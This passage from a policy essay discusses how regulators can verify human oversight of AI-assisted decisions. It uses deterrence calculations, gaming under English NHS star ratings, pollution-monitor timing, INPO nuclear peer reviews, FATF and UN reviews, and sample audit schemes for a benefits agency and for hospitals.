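The accuracy bonus is harder to copy because two assessors may reasonably disagree about a client, whereas two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A bonus for matching the back-check would then encourage auditors to guess what the other assessor will say. It would be safer to pay the bonus only for accuracy on facts, such as whether an override happened, and on cases where several assessors agree.

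### When misreporting pays

A deployer that cares only about money has no reason to misreport if

q × L > G,

where G is its gain from a false report, q is the chance of detection and L is what it loses if caught. Suppose an agency saves €50,000 by inventing a good hit rate instead of hiring more reviewers. The regulator back-checks 20% of reports, and a back-check exposes a false one 70% of the time. The chance of detection is 14%, so the loss must exceed about €357,000. If the regulator back-checks only 5% of reports, the loss must exceed €1.4 million.

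Regulators may struggle to impose penalties that large for a €50,000 offence, particularly on a public agency, whose fines taxpayers would pay. Back-checking more reports is often more realistic. Back-checking cost about $180 per plant a year in Gujarat, according to Duflo and colleagues.

Honest deployers may also fail a back-check through miscounting or bad luck, which weakens deterrence because they risk the penalty anyway. If an honest report has a 4% chance of punishment, lying raises the risk by only ten points, to 14%, and the loss must exceed €500,000 to deter lying. Better measurement therefore strengthens deterrence even if the regulator checks no more reports.

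Within a single deployer, the chance that a spot check includes a false record depends on the number of files sampled, not their share of the total. If 2% of an office's recorded reviews never happened, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them 87% of the time, whether the office has 5,000 records or 500,000. The checker still has to recognise that the record is false.

### Star ratings in English health care

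English health care had strong penalties for missing targets but few checks on the figures. From 2001 the government gave each local health organisation, called a trust, a yearly rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror".

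Reported results improved. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%. Ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but once the target counted towards their star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

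Some of this was gaming. An official study found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50% across trusts, so their response-time percentages were not comparable. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could see them within the four-hour target. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

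Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much of the improvement was real. Official figures showed the share of emergency patients who spent less than four hours in the department rising from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. In surveys, the share rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The periods do not match exactly, and patients may misjudge how long they waited. But if they misjudged by about as much each time, the surveys suggest that the share did rise, but by less than half as much as the hospitals reported.

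Nobody audited the figures systematically, a gap that Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. They note that a suspicious observer might think the government preferred not to look, since finding gaming would have cast doubt on its successes. They compare this with the Soviet Union, where supervisors tolerated or encouraged gaming because their own success depended on the same figures.

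Some critics wanted to abandon targets altogether. Bevan and Hood reply that the alternatives, such as detailed orders from the centre, have well-known problems of their own. Their analysis supports two changes instead. An independent body could audit the data regularly, and the government could give managers less notice of exactly what will count, because publishing everything in real time seems to have made gaming worse. The government published its last star ratings in July 2005, according to a companion article, Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

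### Choosing what to measure, and when

The patient surveys worked as an audit measure, like the low-stakes tests that exposed inflated school scores. An AI regulator could include such a measure from the start. A statistics office could take a few cases from each deployer, have experts decide them again, and publish only the average for all deployers. It would have to refuse any request to identify the worst deployers, or its measure would become another target.

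Using several measures at once also makes gaming harder, unless one trick can improve them all. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating on tests. Likewise, an office's override rate, review times and number of completed reviews may all come from the same log, and anyone who can edit it can improve all three. Combining sources, such as the log, planted errors and appeals from clients, works better. It also helps to pair measures so that improving one tends to worsen the other, as with the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

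The regulator should publish these measures separately. An English NHS trust could have three stars even if one of its clinical services was scandalously poor, because the rating reduced dozens of measures to one score.

Predictable timing weakens even an accurate measurement. Many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses 13 years of satellite data to show that particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal standard, and it almost disappeared when the air had recently been good. There was no gap around sites that monitored every day, and the gap around one-in-six-day sites disappeared after the monitor closed. On monitored days, local governments were also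 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less.

The EPA used its calendar because daily monitoring cost about $41,000 per site a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, and random dates would have been harder to administer. AI deployers can avoid this trade-off because their software can record every decision. The regulator can pick days and files at random after the quarter ends, so an office can't bring in extra staff just for the days that will be inspected.

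An office might respond by deliberately losing unfavorable records. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for strategic shutdowns at more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator could count a missing file as a failed check unless the deployer can document a fault, and require deployers to send a copy of the log elsewhere every day.

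Hiding which indicators will be checked deters more faking than announcing them only if the checks are likely enough and the fines large enough. Suppose a regulator can verify two of ten indicators, and a deployer gains €10,000 from each one it fakes but is fined €40,000 for each fake found. If the regulator picks the two at random and keeps them secret, the expected fine per fake is €8,000, so the deployer profits by faking all ten. If the regulator announces the two in advance, the deployer fakes only the other eight. With a fine of €60,000, the expected fine under secret random checks rises to €12,000, so the deployer fakes none. The economist Edward Lazear made a similar argument in 2006 about speeding drivers and school tests.

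A regulator could also leave the weights uncertain, so that nobody knows whether speed or accuracy will count for more this year. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied this in a model of a worker who knows better than the employer which of two tasks is easier. Uncertain weights led the worker to divide effort more evenly but exposed the worker to more risk. Manheim adds that random weights can seem unfair and that they fit the real goal less well than deliberately chosen ones.

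Any measure will probably need replacing eventually, as people learn how it works. Replacing a measure is different from raising its target each year, which gives managers a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet factories that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%.

### The price of these safeguards

Secret measures conflict with legal certainty. A deployer can reasonably complain if it loses permission to use a system because of a measure it didn't know about, and neither clients nor journalists can criticise a measure they don't know exists. Secrecy also lets officials favour a deployer by choosing convenient measures afterwards. The regulator can avoid most of these problems by publishing every possible measure, its definition and the penalties, and hiding only which cases it will sample and which errors it will plant. Schools do much the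 same when they publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. The regulator could disclose the sampled cases and planted errors once the results are final.

Replacing measures makes it harder to see trends. The usual solution is to run the old and new versions together for a year. If staff catch 90% of the old planted errors and 75% of the new ones in the same year, then 78% on the new ones a year later is an improvement of three points. The overlap can't show whether the scores differ because the new errors are harder or because staff have memorised the old ones. To find out, the testers could keep a random tenth of the original errors secret and first use them several years later. If staff did much worse on these than on the rest of the original set, familiarity would be the likely reason.

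The conflict between learning and punishment is harder to resolve. Bevan and Hood mention a London hospital trust that drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and voluntarily suspended the work. They warn that such openness may not last when targets carry heavy penalties, because organisations learn that they will be punished for honesty. Yet without any penalties, a deployer that performs badly can ignore its results, and in Gujarat the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those with most to fear from the regulator.

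The deterrence condition suggests a compromise in which the regulator treats an honest report of poor oversight leniently, for instance by giving the deployer six months to improve. The deployer then gains less by lying. In the example above, reducing that gain from €50,000 to €20,000 would reduce the necessary penalty from €357,000 to €143,000. The regulator would reserve the heaviest penalties for deployers that falsify or destroy records, or that fail to improve. But leniency also weakens the pressure to have good oversight in the first place, so the regulator can't renew the six months indefinitely.

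### A scheme for 200,000 decisions a year

Suppose a benefits agency makes 200,000 AI-assisted decisions a year. The scheme below combines methods from pollution control, airports and schools. Nobody has tested the combination on AI oversight, and the quantities are illustrative.

| Check | Amount per year | Who does it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log | All 200,000 decisions | The agency, with a daily copy to the regulator | Override rate, share of very short reviews, number of missing records |
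| Planted errors | 1,000 | An independent testing body | Hit rate for each type of error |
| Cases decided again | 2,000 approvals and 400 overrides | An auditor whom the regulator assigns at random | Estimated hit rate and false alarm rate |
| Back-checks on the auditor | 480 of those 2,400 cases | A university that does not audit deployers | How often the auditor was wrong |
| Audit measure | 50 other cases, pooled with those of other deployers | The national statistics office | The average for all deployers |
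| Fallback drill without AI | One, on a date the regulator picks | The agency, with an inspector present | Delay, cases completed, share correct |

With 1,000 planted errors and a hit rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if the testers reuse errors. Having the auditor decide a sample of real cases again shows whether staff do as well on real mistakes. Suppose the agency overrides 10,000 recommendations in a year and approves 190,000. If the auditor finds that 80% of the sampled overrides were right, staff caught about 8,000 errors. If 21 of the 2,000 sampled approvals were wrong, staff missed about 2,000 errors, so their hit rate on real errors is also about 80%.

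This second estimate is much rougher. Given sampling error in the approvals alone, the true number of missed errors could be from about 1,150 to 2,850, and the hit rate from about 74% to 87%. The estimate is still precise enough to reveal a serious problem with the planted errors. If staff caught 97% of them, they were probably too easy to catch or too easy to recognise as planted.

The auditor would serve for three years, receive a fixed fee from a levy on all deployers, and sell nothing else to the agency. It would draw its sample after each quarter ended, and two assessors would decide each case separately. The public would know the rules and sample sizes in advance, but the agency would not know which recommendations contained planted errors. The agency would keep results for individual caseworkers internal and use them only for training. The testing body would replace a third of the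 planted errors each year. The regulator would review the measures every three years and, whenever it changed one, would run the old and new versions together for a year.

If each assessor took half an hour per case, deciding the cases again and back-checking them would take about 2,640 hours a year. That is about 8% of the time caseworkers spend reviewing, if they spend ten minutes on each decision. The same precision would be impractical for a small deployer, which would need almost as large a sample even though it makes fewer decisions. The regulator could sample a few cases from each of many small deployers and publish a combined result, but this would not identify which of them had poor oversight.

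The university and the statistics office should publish their results on dates fixed in advance, without needing the regulator's approval, because a regulator that has promised better oversight will want good figures too.

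## Peer review that finds faults

Back-checks and planted errors can show that a deployer's figures are false or that its staff miss too many mistakes. They are less useful for explaining why this happens or what the deployer should do instead. People who do the same work elsewhere can often explain both, if they are willing to criticise a colleague. Governments in the Open Method of Coordination (OMC) had little reason to criticise each other. Reviewers of American nuclear plants have been much harsher, and international reviews of money-laundering controls and human rights fall in between.

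### Nuclear operators

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to enforce its own standards, and that December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked, because the commission thought oil companies could learn from it.

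INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for that inspection only. The team studied the site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks there, watching operators in simulator exercises and, where possible, during a reactor startup or shutdown. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its reports were not checklists.

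INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of the grades were 1s, and 10% to 15% were 3s or 4s. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5, which no site had received since the late 1980s, led to a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged less to insure sites with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.

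INPO also told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports. Even harsh criticism from peers needed the backing of a regulator's order.

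A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. The oil spill commission gave INPO part of the credit, but nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because no similar group of American plants was outside the scheme. Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, since utilities have commercial reasons to keep their reactors on.

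The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO says the utilities it reviews elect its board every year.

INPO has since set itself a target that could weaken its judgment. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview by Gallier (2026), Place, an INPO executive, explains that it now monitors plants continuously and sorts them into four categories. Just under 70% of plants are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. If INPO decides which plants qualify, it could reach the target by becoming more lenient. Nothing suggests that it has, but an outsider would struggle to tell because the grades are private.

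### Money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from several governments study a country's laws, visit the country and write a report. The country can comment on the draft, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. Since 2013, each report has included 40 ratings for the country's laws and institutions and 11 for how well these work in practice.

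Poor ratings can put a country on a public list, for example if it falls short on 20 of the 40 legal standards or gets the lowest rating on six of the 11 outcomes. Because a single rating can determine whether a country reaches one of these cut-offs, governments have a strong reason to argue over the draft. According to FATF (2022), the Task Force had publicly identified more than 80 countries and territories by April 2022, and over 60 had made enough changes to come off the list.

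Researchers disagree about why the list works. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020), Case-Ruchala and Nance re-examined the evidence on banks. In a later version of their analysis, they note that missing data had cut Morse's main model from 47 countries to ten. With the full sample, listing had no significant effect on bank lending. They also found no general harm to investment or development aid. If they are right, governments have been changing their laws to avoid a punishment that markets seldom deliver, and the threat can work only as long as governments believe in it.

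For years the evaluations mostly encouraged countries to pass laws. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) examined the 2003–2012 round and found that evaluators had looked almost entirely at formal compliance. Countries with high corruption and huge illicit flows received ratings on the core standards similar to those of much cleaner countries. Many evaluators had assessed only one country, so they had little to compare it with.

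FATF responded with 11 ratings for effectiveness. Among the 120 countries and territories evaluated by the end of 2021, satisfactory performance was 76% for laws and regulations but only 21% for effectiveness. FATF itself complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach. The low effectiveness figure counts in the reviewers' favour, since a panel that was only going through the motions would probably not have failed so many of its members.

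Countries also prepare for the visit. In a sample of 59, nearly two thirds had finished their latest assessment of money-laundering risks within the year before it. Britain produced a surge of new strategies between 2015 and 2018. *No Rest for the Wicked*, from the British security think tank RUSI, remarks that "a cynic might say" this was largely for the country's evaluation in 2018. Britain then received some of the best marks of any country. Tom Keatinge of RUSI pointed out that it was still central to global money-laundering schemes and questioned the relevance of the evaluation. This doesn't prove the marks wrong, because a very large financial centre could have better controls than most and still attract more dirty money. Preparation isn't always for show either, since a law passed for the visitors stays in force after they leave.

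In October 2025 the Task Force adopted the first two reports from a new round of reviews. The new round puts more emphasis on results, according to FATF (2025). Five more reports had followed by June 2026, but seven are too few to show whether countries are changing their conduct.

### Human rights

The Universal Periodic Review, which the United Nations set up in 2006, covers all 193 member states in cycles of about four and a half years. A state reports on its own human rights record, and UN staff add material from other sources, including civil society. Other governments then question the state and make recommendations. The final report lists the recommendations the state accepts and those it doesn't, and at the next review the state has to describe its progress. Reviewers do not visit the country, and a state faces no penalty for ignoring their recommendations.

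In Allegra Lab's *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book*, Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking say that ritualism is especially common in responses to human rights rules. They do not equate it with failure, because a state that must regularly account for itself in public may change what it does. Many contributors to the book they edited on the peer review process observed that governments take criticism from other governments more seriously than criticism from expert committees. Some worried that the process might undermine those committees, a risk that would also arise if AI regulators let peer review replace inspection.

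There is little evidence of how the UN process affects human rights. Roland Chauville's chapter in the book, as summarised by UPR Info, lists the rate at which states implemented recommendations as a success of the first cycle, and weak procedures and a lack of follow-up as failures. That rate is hard to interpret because states choose which recommendations to accept. But their refusals at least go on record, where campaigners can quote them, whereas governments in the OMC could negotiate away an unwelcome recommendation before anyone outside saw it.

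### Conditions for criticism

| | INPO | Money laundering | Human rights | OMC meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Somewhat | Little | Little |
| Reviewers see the work | Two weeks on site | A visit | No | A visit to a policy the host chose |
| Protection against traded favours | Permanent staff, and peers from other companies | Experts from several governments | None | None |
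| Follow-up | Extra attention for weak plants | Regular reports | At the next review | None required |
| Sanction in reserve | Insurer and regulator | Public list | None | None |

Only INPO clearly meets all five conditions, so these cases can't show which of them are necessary, though other cases help a little. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation after Bhopal, yet members of Responsible Care, which had no penalties, did no better than other firms, so shared exposure was not enough. American electric utilities wrote a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. One accident is weak evidence, but the same broad industry had policed its nuclear plants while a regulator was watching.

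The money-laundering reviews suggest that peer review also depends on what reviewers examine, a condition the table leaves out. For years these reviews had visits and a sanction that countries feared but no ratings for effectiveness, and during that time countries mainly passed laws. A sanction makes people work harder on whatever the reviewers examine, so it can increase symbolic compliance if the reviewers examine the wrong thing.

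### Do AI deployers meet them?

Most AI deployers have less reason than nuclear operators to care about one another's failures. If one company's hiring software rejects good applicants, its rivals can hire them. Deployers that use the same product have more reason to care, because a mistake in one office will probably turn up in the others. A mutual insurer could also give deployers a reason, since each member would help to pay for the others' accidents. Nuclear operators also lacked solidarity before Three Mile Island, when each utility behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*.

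Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The oil spill commission expected companies to worry about showing their technology to competitors and about breaking antitrust law by cooperating. INPO now faces a similar problem with the developers of new reactors, and is drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them. AI deployers have one advantage, because a reviewer of human oversight needs to see what staff do with the system's output but does not usually need to examine the supplier's model. But case files contain personal data, and how a company has organised its work around AI may be valuable to a rival.

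A deployer reviewing a competitor may be too harsh, whereas a government reviewing a friendly government would be too polite. With thousands of deployers to choose from, a regulator could draw reviewers at random from organisations that don't compete with the host. To prevent exchanges of favours, it could also exclude anyone whose employer the host had recently reviewed. Permanent staff would make the teams' standards more consistent. It also helps if the reviewing body is willing to embarrass its own members, as the Financial Action Task Force was when it put Türkiye on its grey list.

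Follow-up would have to be faster than in any of these schemes. AI products change within months, so reviewers who come every two years might examine a system that the deployer is about to replace. A major update should trigger a short return visit.

The sanction may be the hardest condition to meet. Even once the EU's delayed high-risk rules apply, a regulator will hesitate to make a deployer switch off a system the deployer can't work without. The fallback drills described earlier would help, because a threat to suspend the AI is believable only if the deployer has shown that it can manage without the system for a while.

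### A review for hospitals

Hospitals are a promising place to start, since many serve different areas and their staff already share professional standards. Suppose 60 hospitals use AI to draft reports on emergency scans, and a radiologist must approve or correct each draft.

A team of six visits each hospital for a week every two years. Two members are permanent staff of an independent review body, two are clinicians on loan to it for a year, and two work at other hospitals and join for that visit only. Nobody comes from the AI supplier or a local competitor. With 30 visits a year, the permanent and loaned staff have 120 places to fill, which would take 12 people making ten visits each. Each hospital would also lend one person for one visit a year.

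The body should be separate from any trade association. The oil spill commission ruled out the American Petroleum Institute as a host for a similar scheme because the institute lobbied for the industry. INPO's training accreditation is a better model, since three of the five members who decide each case come from outside the nuclear utilities.

Before the visit, the team studies the hospital's logs and its results on planted errors, and picks which shifts to observe, including a night shift. On site, its members sit beside the radiologists and note whether each one looks at the scan before reading the draft, and whom they call when the system seems faulty. The team follows some corrected reports to the ward to see whether the treating doctor received the correction in time. It also copies INPO's use of simulators by having staff read 20 old scans, some with wrong drafts.

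People work more carefully when someone is watching, so the team compares what it sees with the logs from ordinary weeks. If radiologists spend three minutes on a scan during the visit but spent 40 seconds on similar scans the month before, the team has found a problem even if no one admits to it.

The review body privately tells all 60 chief executives every hospital's grade. It publishes the findings and the average results without naming hospitals. After six months it names any hospital that has not corrected a serious fault. If patients are in immediate danger, it tells the health regulator the same day.

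Each finding needs a responsible manager and a deadline. *Healthcare system intervention for prevention of birth injuries*, an evaluation of a programme in which maternity units assessed themselves and reviewed one another, found that the peer review had limited effects and concluded that feedback and a clear action plan were important additions. The team should also separate what the hospital can fix from what it can't. Federici argues in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* that anti-money-laundering evaluators expect too much because they treat a country's circumstances as mere background. A small hospital with one radiologist at night, for example, can't have a second one check doubtful scans unless somebody pays for it.

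Findings should also change the indicators. Suppose the team discovers that the software sends its draft to the ward immediately, so some corrections arrive after the doctor has acted. A hospital with 200 overrides in a quarter, 50 of them too late, has protected at most 150 patients. The review body would redefine an override as a correction that reaches the doctor before treatment, and every hospital would report the new figure. To make sure such findings are used, the body could adopt a rule that when the same fault is found at three hospitals, it must either revise the indicator or publish its reason for keeping the old one.

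### Harshness and candour

The main objection to this kind of review is that people hide their mistakes from harsh critics. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* describes a children's hospital that made its peer review less punitive because the traditional process had not created an open environment for learning. Fear of reprisals can also be dangerous. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, 46% of crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues were afraid to report unsafe situations.

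INPO's record suggests that reviewers can be hard on an organisation without frightening everyone in it. INPO's reviewers address their criticism to the chief executive, who has the power to fix the problem, and keep it from the public. Reviewers who watch the work themselves depend less on what staff are willing to tell them. In the hospital scheme, managers would have to answer for the share of planted errors the hospital caught, but they would not learn which radiologist had missed which error.

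When review results are private, patients don't know which badly graded hospitals to avoid, and outsiders can't check whether the reviewers have become too lenient. Britain may soon provide some evidence on how open a review can be and still work. RUSI's *Opening the Door* reports that Britain is the first country to open its money-laundering evaluation, due in 2027, to researchers and civic groups.

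Giving hospitals six months before naming them is a compromise, like the leniency towards honest reports suggested earlier. It will not persuade every manager to be frank, but allowing more time for faults that staff point out themselves than for faults the visitors find would help.
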